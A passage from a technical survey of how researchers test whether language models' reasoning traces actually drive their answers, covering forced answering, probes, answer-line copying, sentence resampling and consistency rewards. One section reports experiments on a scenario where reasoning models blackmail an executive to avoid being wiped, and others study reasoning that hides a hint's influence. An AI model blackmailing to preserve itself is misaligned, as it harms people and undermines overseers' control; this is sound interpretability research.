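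Perfect agreement can also be an artefact of decoding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that a model that always picks the most likely token will reproduce the rest of its trace when resumed from any point in it. The answer will therefore match no matter where in the trace the model settled on it. Random sampling avoids this problem, and so does forcing an answer before the model writes the remaining text.

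### Whether a forced answer is the model's own

A model rarely has to answer mid-argument in normal use. When researchers close its trace there and ask for an option, the model must name one, which may be a guess it would have dropped a few sentences later. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add push the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate. The brief flips in the Datta experiments show how unstable forced answers can be. Qwen3-4B averaged 2.0 flips per multiple-choice trace and 3.4 per mathematics trace.

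The definition of the last switch partly answers the objection, because a guess that the model later drops appears in the sequence as a switch and so doesn't count as the fixed answer. But this works only in hindsight, because at sentence three a guess the model will keep looks the same as one it will drop. Stopping early therefore reduces accuracy somewhat.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser definition, placing commitment at the first point where the forced answer is correct, even if the model later moves away from it. If C were the correct answer in the invented sequence above, this definition would count the model as committed to C by the first sentence, although the model went on to answer D. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separately records whether the model can give the correct answer at a given point and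 whether the answer stays correct at every later point. It also excludes cases in which the model responds to a request for an answer by continuing to calculate.

Forcing can also miss an answer that the activations already contain. For the smaller models in the *Reasoning Theater* experiments, forced answers were often less accurate than the probe's. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of forced answers even fell in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models, when interrupted, rely too heavily on the calculation in progress and produce a plausible answer from it.

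Their probe addresses the main part of the objection because it predicts the final answer from the ordinary trace, without asking the model for one. The early answers on MMLU therefore can't be only a product of interrupting the model. Taken alone, the probe's later rise on GPQA-Diamond is weaker evidence, because the probe was trained on MMLU and may simply transfer poorly. But forced answering doesn't depend on that training and shows a similar rise, so the two methods support each other.

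Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on the answers that models eventually gave, so those probes provide an independent check on forced answers. The probes in the Datta and Scalena experiments were trained on forced answers, so they may reproduce any distortion that forcing introduces.

The probe cannot show that the model had decided on an answer. It is trained to detect anything in the activations that predicts the final answer, including a preference that the model might still revise. In the Python example, it gave 90% confidence to an answer that the model later rejected. The random-label control shows that the probe can't succeed by memorizing its training data, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

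Changing the activations directly is a stronger test. Cox and colleagues pushed them in the direction that their probe associated with the opposite answer. This often reversed the answers of ordinary instruction-following models, but changed few answers in a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Instruct preferred "yes" or "no" while it wrote short solutions to simple arithmetic questions. The preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. Altering the activations shifted the preference but did not reliably change the written answer. The preference also depended partly on the wording of the candidate answers. There is good evidence that final answers are often predictable early, but much less evidence that the early signal causes them.

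The rest of a trace can still change an answer that no longer depends on it. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in traces by GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 problems and then forced a new answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the point where confidence had risen most, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they changed half of them, it kept its answer 72% of the time. When they instead changed half of the numbers before that point and removed the later text, the model kept its answer only 27% of the time. The earlier text therefore mattered more, but the later text still had an effect. Cox and colleagues found a similar effect with questions about anachronisms. Their models hardly needed a trace to answer these questions, yet a trace arguing for the wrong answer changed more than half of the answers in every model.

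## Traces whose stated answer contradicts their reasoning

A model can give the same answer each time it is run on the same trace by copying a sentence such as "The answer is 24", without using the steps before it. To measure how often this happens, Garcia gave open-weight models complete solutions to GSM8K word problems and altered the steps, the line that states the answer, or both. The models read the whole text and then gave a final answer, always choosing the most likely token.

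### Removing the answer line

Garcia began with a common type of faithfulness test, which introduces errors into one part of a solution at a time to see which part the answer depends on. Without a solution to read, Qwen 2.5-3B answered only 6% of the questions correctly. With one, its accuracy was:

| Solution | No errors | Errors in first third | Errors in middle third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
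| With the answer line | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without the answer line | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

Errors in the last third cause a loss of 76 percentage points when the answer line is present and 4 points when it is removed. Most of the larger loss therefore comes from altering one sentence, and testing only the version with the answer line would make the last few steps seem far more important than they are. The paper describes the comparison as 300 matched pairs, although its tables list only 100 questions for the version with the answer line. The gap between 76 and 4 points is too large for this discrepancy to matter.

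The 4-point figure is less certain, because Garcia replaced the answer line with a filler sentence. In a similar test with Qwen 2.5-7B, errors in the last third raised accuracy, and Garcia attributes this to the errors removing the filler. If the errors fell mostly on the filler for Qwen 2.5-3B too, the 4-point figure is weak evidence about the last reasoning steps.

Two other models showed the same pattern. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, errors in the last third of solutions to competition problems lowered the score by 63 points with the answer line and 3 points without it. For Qwen 2.5-14B on GSM8K, the drops were 17 points and 2 points. Qwen3-8B's results don't fit the pattern, though Garcia counts them as support. Errors in the last third didn't lower its score with the answer line and lowered it by 2.7 points without it.

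### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line independently.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B, correct answers | Qwen3-8B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

When the answer line was correct, errors in the steps hardly changed how often the models returned that answer. This is a serious problem for using agreement to detect lucky guesses. If a sound trace and a faulty one both stated the correct answer, Qwen 2.5-3B would return that answer 100% of the time from the sound trace and 95% from the faulty one. By the formula given earlier for a two-valued score, agreement would separate the two kinds of trace with an AUROC of only 0.525 for Qwen 2.5-3B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B.

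Correct steps helped more when the answer line was wrong, raising accuracy by 38 points for Qwen 2.5-3B and by 31 for Qwen3-8B. Garcia concludes that correct reasoning matters far less than the answer line, but bases this on cases with a correct answer line, where accuracy was already close to its maximum.

Garcia calls the combination of correct steps and a wrong answer line the conflicting-answer test, and ran it on models of several sizes. These results come from 100 questions with the same wording for every model:

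| Model | Gave the correct answer | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 41% | 59% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

On a larger set of 500 questions, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 63% of the time. Larger models followed it less often, but size is not the only factor, since the rates for the two 14-billion-parameter models in the table differ by a factor of five. Wording matters too. With a more emphatic wrong line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it every time, Mistral-7B 98% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48% of the time. The 1% rate for Qwen 2.5-32B was measured only with the milder wording.

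Counting only the answers that match the wrong line can understate the line's effect. Phi-4's accuracy was 46 points lower when the line was wrong (39%) than when it was correct (85%), but it gave the line's wrong answer only 30% of the time.

Qwen 2.5-32B could answer 30% of the questions without seeing a solution, so it might have avoided following the wrong line by ignoring the text. Garcia checked this on the 70 questions the model could not answer alone. The model followed the wrong line on one of them and answered 93% correctly, so it must have used the steps.

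Garcia also tested several explanations for the copying:

- **Unfamiliar text.** Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong line 69% of the time after steps that it had written itself, which is close to the 63% for solutions supplied by Garcia.
- **Training to follow instructions.** The version of Qwen 2.5-7B without this training followed the wrong line more often, 90% of the time against 59%.
- **The mere presence of a wrong answer.** When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.
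- **Copying of digits.** On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 76% of the time.

### Strict and corrected counts

Some of these figures depend on how Garcia counted answers. With the emphatic wording, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B often put a minus sign in front of a number, writing −260 instead of 260. A strict count treats −260 as a different answer. Garcia's corrected count ignores the sign, which changes the results for Qwen 2.5-7B considerably:

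| Measure | Strict | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, full correct solution | 65.5% | 99% |
| Correct answers, steps without an answer line | 32% | 99% |
| Correct answers, correct steps and a wrong line | 0% | 0% |
| Followed the wrong line | 30% | 100% |

The correction seems reasonable, because a model that writes −260 after reading "The answer is 260" has almost certainly taken the number from that line. It also doesn't change the most important result, that the model never gave the correct answer when the line was wrong. But the 100% depends on this correction, and the strict figure is 30%. For Mistral-7B, the correction makes little difference (95.2% strict, 98% corrected).

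### Calculating while writing, copying while reading

Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and made it answer at once. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after it, 14% after the second step and 27% after the third, compared with 56% for complete solutions. Of the answers it eventually got right, only 3.5% were available after one step (4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B). These arithmetic problems therefore differ from the multiple-choice questions on which models often have their answer from the start. But these percentages count only correct answers available after one step, so they exclude any answer the model settled on at the second step and any wrong answer it had from the beginning.

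A model can work through a problem step by step while writing and still copy the stated answer when it reads the text back. It has no answer line to copy until it writes one, but after that, repeating the line is usually the most likely continuation.

Copying also happens in ordinary responses. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K. When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the trace at least 96% of the time overall, and 90.5% to 95.7% of the time when the answer was wrong. The models may well have calculated the last number from the earlier steps, so copying it is not evidence that those steps were useless.

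### Evidence from other studies

Garcia's paper seems to have no published reply or direct replication, but several studies include similar experiments. Cui, Hooi and colleagues had already reported in *Process or Result?* (2025) that altering the end of a trace can lead reasoning models to ignore correct steps.

Liu ran the closest independent test. When Liu left the correct steps in place but replaced the answer with a wrong number, Qwen 2.5-1.5B copied the wrong number 92% of the time, Llama 3.2-1B 91% and Gemma 2-2B 57%. Their accuracy was between 1% and 8%, about the same as when the steps were wrong too. Liu then cut the trace just before the correct answer first appeared, keeping about 80% of the text. Accuracy rose to 40% for Qwen, 18% for Llama and 6% for Gemma. Qwen and Llama could therefore finish the calculation on a fair number of questions, but mostly failed to when there was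 a wrong number to copy.

Qwen 2.5-7B copied a wrong number only 9.5% of the time in Liu's test but followed a wrong line 59% to 100% of the time in Garcia's. Liu added the wrong number after the correct answer, whereas Garcia replaced the line that stated the correct answer, so the model still had a correct statement to use in Liu's test. Differences in wording may also contribute to the gap. In Liu's test, Qwen 2.5-1.5B copied the wrong number 89% of the time when it came in the phrase "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone and 21% when it came after the word "Note".

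The strongest contrary evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models complete traces for questions in general knowledge, logic and medicine. In the setup they examined most closely, deleting every sentence that declared the answer lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. These results show that a trace can be useful without an answer line to copy. The models might still follow a false answer line, though, since that is a stronger manipulation than replacing words.

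Even when copying is ruled out, the model may not be relying on the logical sequence of the steps. In one of Wang and Wei's setups, the model scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro without a trace, 84.2% with it, and 83.5% after they shuffled its sentences. It still scored 69.6% when they shuffled all the words.

Garcia's evidence is limited because it comes from one independent author, who tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on short arithmetic solutions with a standard last line. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

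Garcia also claims to have reproduced the protocol of Lanham and colleagues and reversed its conclusion, but the two designs differ. In Lanham's experiment, the model rewrote everything after the inserted mistake, so no old answer line remained. Garcia's criticism applies more strongly to tests that alter one step and keep the rest. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, reports that in about a fifth of trials with eleven frontier models, the answer stayed the same after an error in one step. If the original answer was still in the text, the models could have copied it.

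### Three controls for answer regeneration

Garcia recommends three controls for studies that introduce errors into traces: testing the model with the question alone, recording where the trace states its answer, and altering every part of the trace instead of only one. Researchers can also apply all three to tests that keep the trace and regenerate the answer.

Yu and colleagues included a question-only control in TrAC, but Wang and colleagues had none in their check of correct traces, so some of their 96–99% reproduction rate may come from questions the model could answer without the trace. For this control, Garcia requires only that the trace improve average accuracy by a statistically significant amount. For regeneration, comparing results on each question would be better, because traces can have a large average effect and still have no effect on questions the model finds easy.

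Deleting the last line, as Wang and colleagues did, is not enough to check the format, because the trace may also state the answer earlier. A second model can be used to find where the answer first appears. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a judge model receives a trace in ten segments and marks the earliest one that states the complete correct answer. For regeneration, the judge should look for the original answer, correct or not, since models copy wrong answers too.

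Researchers could then cut the trace just before that point. Liu's results suggest that this would make a large difference for small models. Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave the correct answer every time from a complete correct trace, but only 40% of the time from the shortened one. Copying doesn't explain the whole drop, because the cut often removes the last calculation too. In about three quarters of the cases where a model still answered correctly, the answer was one arithmetic operation away from the last number left in the trace.

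Regenerating the answer after a complete trace tests only one position. Repeating the test with the trace cut at several points would show where the original answer starts to return. If it returned much more often only once the trace included the sentence that states it, that would suggest copying, while a gradual rise would suggest that earlier steps contribute. When Wang and Wei removed more and more text from the end of their traces, accuracy fell gradually, almost in a straight line. The SCS experiments also cut traces at several points, but compared the cuts only by the model's accuracy after training, which does not show where in a trace the continuations began to agree.

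## Resampling single sentences

Cutting a trace before and after each sentence and sampling continuations from each cut can show where the continuations start to agree on an answer, and which sentence moved them towards it. The finished trace can't show this, because it is only one of many that the model could have written. Even if it includes "Let me convert this to decimal" and ends in the right answer, the model might have reached that answer without the sentence.

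To test whether a sentence in a reasoning trace affects the final answer, researchers sample two sets of continuations, one starting just before the sentence, so the model can write something else, and one starting just after it. If the answers in the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the sentence had an effect.

### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations at every sentence of 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that its answers could change, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem.

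They compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart:

Σ_a p_without(a) · ln[p_without(a) / p_with(a)]

Here p_with is the distribution of answers after the sentence, and p_without is the distribution when the model writes something else in its place. The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which makes the two distributions look alike even if the sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations that begin with a sentence that differs in meaning from the original, as measured by a separate language model.

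Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the continuations divide as follows:

| Continuations | Number | End in A | KL divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the original sentence | 100 | 80% | – |
| From just before it, all | 100 | 60% | 0.10 |
| From just before it, starting with a different sentence | 50 | 40% | 0.38 |

The original sentence makes A 20 percentage points more likely than before the model wrote it, and 40 points more likely than if the model had written something different. The second comparison is noisier because it uses only the continuations that start differently. With 50 of these, the standard error of the 40-point difference is about 7 points. With only eight, it would be about 17. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten such continuations.

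KL divergence also doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. A sentence that lowered A from 60% to 20% would score 0.38 too. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. They instead measure how much each step changes the probability of the trace's original answer, without filtering by meaning. If A is the original answer, the sentence in the earlier example scores +20 points.

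In the *Thought Anchors* experiments, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Du and colleagues found a partly different pattern when they tested Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode. In correct responses, both expressions of doubt and calculations were among the steps most likely to matter.

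Forced answering gives calculations more weight than resampling does. One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence under resampling but not under forced answering, because the model had only started the conversion and could not yet give the result.

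Resampling can also give a necessary step a score of zero. If the model would perform a calculation in every continuation, writing it down doesn't change the distribution of answers, even though the answer depends on the calculation. A low score therefore means only that the sentence had little effect on which answers the model was already likely to give.

### Ideas that return after removal

A model that writes a different sentence may still come back to the original idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns, which they call its resilience:

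1. They cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. They search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is similar enough, they cut just before it and let the model continue again. Otherwise they stop.

The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea comes back. If it returns at sentence 26, then at sentence 31, and then not at all, the score is 2. The revised importance measure counts only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears later.

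Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario by Lynch and colleagues in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

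The traces often state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival," but removing these self-preservation sentences had little effect on the likelihood of blackmail, which suggests that the stated motive did not drive the choice. Their revised importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points for a choice between two outcomes near 50%. They also had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences had almost no effect. Sentences that made a plan were harder to remove and had more influence on the outcome.

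The score for planning is high partly because of how the revised measure works. A trace that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. The same bias should have raised the score for self-preservation, so the very low score there is more convincing. The labelling rules make that low score more convincing still, because they counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation.

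Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models act to preserve themselves. The emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt, so a model could respond to the threat without stating the motive. Removing one sentence about survival may also leave others that express the same motive in different words. The experiment gives good evidence that the stated reason had little effect on the choice, but it doesn't identify the real reason.

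### Inserted text and the model's own text

Many tests of reasoning traces insert text the model didn't write. To see whether this matters, Macar and colleagues added sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or the same model's other traces. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

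The inserted sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds reduced blackmail by up to 100%. The results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario, where the model could expose private information to others.

A second measurement covers only the text just before and after the new sentence. It records how often the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

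| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, ignored / changed plan (%) | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 49.9 |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 48.6 |
| Same model, same point | 11.4 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored inserted sentences more than twice as often as its own. But it changed its immediate plan about equally often after both kinds, so much of the difference in the final outcome must arise later, when the model returns to its earlier plan. In mathematics, the model ignored its own sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

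The difference in effect must come from the sentences' content or from how well they fit the surrounding text. A language model computes its next words from the preceding text, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whoever wrote it. In one example, the inserted sentence "But I'm not sure," which could have gone almost anywhere, followed a remark about Kyle's passcode, and the model moved on to the emails. In another, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have the passcode, then wrote "However, that's speculative." This raised a doubt about a specific idea, and the model dropped that idea and considered writing to the board instead.

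In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites the text as "not me" or "not relevant". Evidence from another experiment favours "not relevant". In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the traces of four large open-weight models and asked the models whether anyone had changed them. The models did only slightly better than chance, and no better with their own traces than with those of other models. Without a warning that the trace might have been edited, they performed at chance.

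Models were better at locating irrelevant steps added to a trace than at locating other edits. When Napa and colleagues told the models that the trace contained an added step, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on a set of multiple-choice questions. They located paraphrased or deleted steps less than 10% of the time. A model may react to an edit without being able to report it, so these results don't completely rule out the "not me" explanation.

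Tests that insert an error and watch the model recover may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on reasoning it writes itself. The size of the underestimate depends on the task and the type of text. The small models in Garcia's experiments often followed an inserted answer line even when it contradicted all the steps before it.

### A hint that the trace never mentions

In the hint experiment, Macar and colleagues copied parts of a trace written with a misleading hint into a prompt without one. They first had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one trace that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

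A post about this research, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, illustrates the method with invented numbers. Without a hint, the model might give the wrong answer 10% of the time. With the first eight sentences of the hinted trace copied in, it might do so 30% of the time. Neither prompt contains the hint, so the 20-point increase must come from those sentences.

Part of the gradual rise in the actual experiment comes from selecting traces that ended in the hinted answer. Bachmann and colleagues proved the same effect for traces that ended in the correct answer. Traces in which the model reached the same wrong answer without a hint would make a useful comparison.

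According to the post, the sentences that most increased the rate of the hinted answer also tended to be those that the hint had made more likely. The word "Wait", which often signals reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. With a hint, the reasoning seems to have contained more arguments for the hinted answer and less questioning of them.

Small changes of this kind can add up. In the post's hypothetical example, a hint raises the probability of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%. If a trace has ten independent places where such a sentence could appear, the chance of at least one rises from 40% to 65%. The hint can therefore affect the answer through the trace even if no sentence mentions it or contains an obvious error. In informal tests described in the post, even frontier models that could answer the questions themselves often accepted this kind of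 flawed reasoning.

The job-candidate experiment supports the same conclusion. Changing only the candidate's name, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity, affected how often the model recommended an interview. Macar and colleagues estimated that differences in the traces' statements about the candidate accounted for 77.5% of this effect on average. The estimate is based on statistical association, which was significant for five of the eight résumés.

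Leaving the hint in the prompt can hide the effect of the reasoning text on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about who was at fault in a personal conflict, with and without a suggested verdict. The suggestion raised agreement with that verdict from 37% to 95%. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the suggestion, but in only 15% with it. Once the prompt has made an answer nearly certain, no later sentence can make it much more likely. Macar and colleagues could measure the effect of the sentences because they had removed the hint.

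### The cost of resampling every sentence

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations at each sentence takes about 14,400 continuations per trace. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, they average about 2,100 tokens and total about 30 million, or 7,200 times the length of the original trace. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analyzing traces afterward than to monitoring a model while it runs.

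Spreading the samples over many traces reduces the computation needed for each trace. For the job-candidate experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, sampled only one continuation from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This measures the typical effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in one trace.

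Other methods avoid resampling. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model from using one sentence while it processed the later ones, and measured how much its predictions changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids resampling because of the computation it requires, and fits a causal model of how earlier parts of a trace affect later ones. These methods study how a sentence affects text the model has already written, so they can't show how the trace would have continued if the model had written something else.

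### What agreement at one cut leaves out

A reproduction rate at a fixed cut, such as the first 75% of a trace, doesn't show how the trace reached that rate. In a geometry solution that Du and colleagues examined, a sentence about a possible "error in the problem setup" had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. After a later sentence correctly suggested that point A might be misplaced, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. A cut near the end would give this trace the same reproduction rate as one that stood at 94% from the start.

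Tracking an answer's probability through the whole trace also shows how wrong answers form. In Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, 1% to 3% of incorrect responses were likely to end in their wrong answer from the first step. About half reached it suddenly, with a single step accounting for at least half of the rise in probability. With reasoning mode on, 12.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's incorrect responses were likely to end in their wrong answer from the first step, and 59% approached it gradually. These results come from small models on mathematics problems.

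Continuing from a step that raises the chance of a correct answer isn't necessarily better than starting again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from points within a trace with making new attempts that use the same total number of tokens. In only 1 of 178 cases, continuing from a point in the trace gave an advantage that new attempts could not match. This limits what a developer gains by keeping a promising partial trace, but it doesn't show that the sentences in the trace had no effect on the answer.

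The steps that matter are also rare and hard to recognize by reading. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step and looked for steps that changed the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning mode, about 2% of steps met this threshold. The team then trained other language models to find these steps from the text alone. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% met the threshold in incorrect responses, but only 8% to 16% did in correct ones.

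## Other training rewards for agreement between trace and answer

Self-Consistency Sampling measures agreement by having the model rewrite the end of its trace. Four other methods leave the trace unchanged and measure how well it fits an answer. ACRE has the model answer again after the options are shuffled. CoVo tracks which candidate answer is most probable at each point of the trace. CORA uses a second model to compare the trace with the answer, and Rita measures how probable the trace makes the correct answer.

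### Drift between trace and answer under outcome rewards

The ACRE, CORA and Rita papers all argue that ordinary outcome rewards can weaken the link between trace and answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained on written examples of reasoning and trained it further with either plain GRPO or ACRE. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer was consistent with its trace. A second test kept the model's trace, reordered the options and checked whether the model chose the same option again.

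| Test | Benchmark | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) | After ACRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged consistent | MathVista (mathematics with images) | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Judged consistent | MMVU (expert questions about videos) | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Same option after shuffling | MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same option after shuffling | VideoMME (general video questions) | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
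| Same option after shuffling | TempCompass (events over time in videos) | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |

Judged consistency fell by 3.9 and 2.6 points under GRPO. Human experts checked 50 responses per benchmark and found three fewer consistent ones on MathVista and two fewer on MMVU. But agreement after shuffling rose on every benchmark, so whether GRPO weakened the link between trace and answer depends on the test.

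In another model, Video-R1-7B, most mismatches on MMVU had correct reasoning and a wrong answer. These made up 18.4% of responses, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. An outcome reward discourages the correct reasoning in the first group because the answers are wrong.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen vision-language models with GRPO on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles. They sampled responses from early, middle and late in each run, and GPT-5 labelled about 719,000 of them. Inconsistency between trace and answer persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the trace. This fits the idea that the model learns to answer correctly without learning to write a trace that leads to the answer.

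*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) measures drift in a task where a model must find an object that meets a need, such as something to hold soapy water, and draw a box around it. The outcome reward is the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover (intersection over union, or IoU). Training on this reward raised the share of correct boxes from 61.4% to 62.7%. Responses with a correct box but the wrong object name also rose, from 4.0% to 5.0% of all responses, a statistically significant increase over 10,000 test questions.

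Sun and colleagues also report that 15.8% of the boxes newly corrected by training came with the wrong object name, 2.4 times the rate among correct boxes before training. That comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because the newly corrected boxes come from questions the model had previously failed, where it was probably already more likely to misidentify the object. They also used the object name, which is part of the final answer, as a stand-in for what the trace concluded, and did not check the trace itself.

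### ACRE: the same trace with shuffled options

ACRE (Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning) uses the shuffling test as a training reward. The model writes a trace and an answer, then receives the same trace with the options in a different order and answers again. This assumes that a sound trace identifies the correct option by its content, so the order of the options should not matter.

The consistency reward depends on whether the two answers agree and whether they are correct. If a correct first answer also earns an outcome reward of 1, the best setting gives these totals, leaving aside rewards for format and length:

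| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

According to the abstract, the reward is high "only if" both answers agree and are correct, but a correct answer that changes after shuffling loses only 0.1. The larger effect is on traces whose first answer is wrong and whose second is correct. They receive 0.9 instead of nothing, which partly protects sound reasoning from being penalized for a slip in the final answer.

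If a trace correctly concludes "the answer is (C)" and shuffling moves the correct option to A, a model that copies the letter chooses a wrong option, although the reasoning has not changed. Huang and colleagues blame traces that end with a letter for the low agreement after supervised training. But with four options in a fully random order, a copied letter would still point to the original option a quarter of the time, and agreement on TempCompass was only 5.9%. Either the shuffle rarely left the chosen option in place or something else also changed the answers.

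The reward therefore encourages the model to name an option's content instead of its letter. With four options and a random shuffle, a correct trace that leads the model to copy a letter earns a consistency reward of 0.925 on average, while one that leads it to copy the content earns 1. The difference is small, but GRPO magnifies it when every rollout in a group has a correct first answer. So some of ACRE's improvement on the shuffling test may come from a change in how traces word their conclusions. Even after ACRE training, the model changed its choice on about 83% of TempCompass questions.

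Compared with plain GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points. The researchers also compared six reward settings on MMVU, so the best setting has an advantage there. All six beat plain GRPO, by 3.3 points on average.

ACRE increased training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours, in one comparison. The model processes the trace a second time but generates only a new answer. Self-Consistency Sampling increased training time by 38%, though the two measurements used different data and hardware.

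### CoVo: steady progress towards an answer, without correct answers

CoVo, short for "consistency and volatility", needs no answer key. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) sample 16 responses to a question and list the distinct final answers. They then split each trace into steps and use a form of forced answering, measuring how probable each listed answer would be if the model had to answer at each step.

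The distance from an intermediate state s_i to an answer y is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

d(s_i, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ_j log p(y_j | s_i, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

State s_0 is the question alone, and each later state adds one step of the trace. For a trace with T states:

- Consistency is the share of states at which the trace's own final answer is the nearest candidate.
- Volatility is i/T, where s_i is the last state at which another candidate is nearer.

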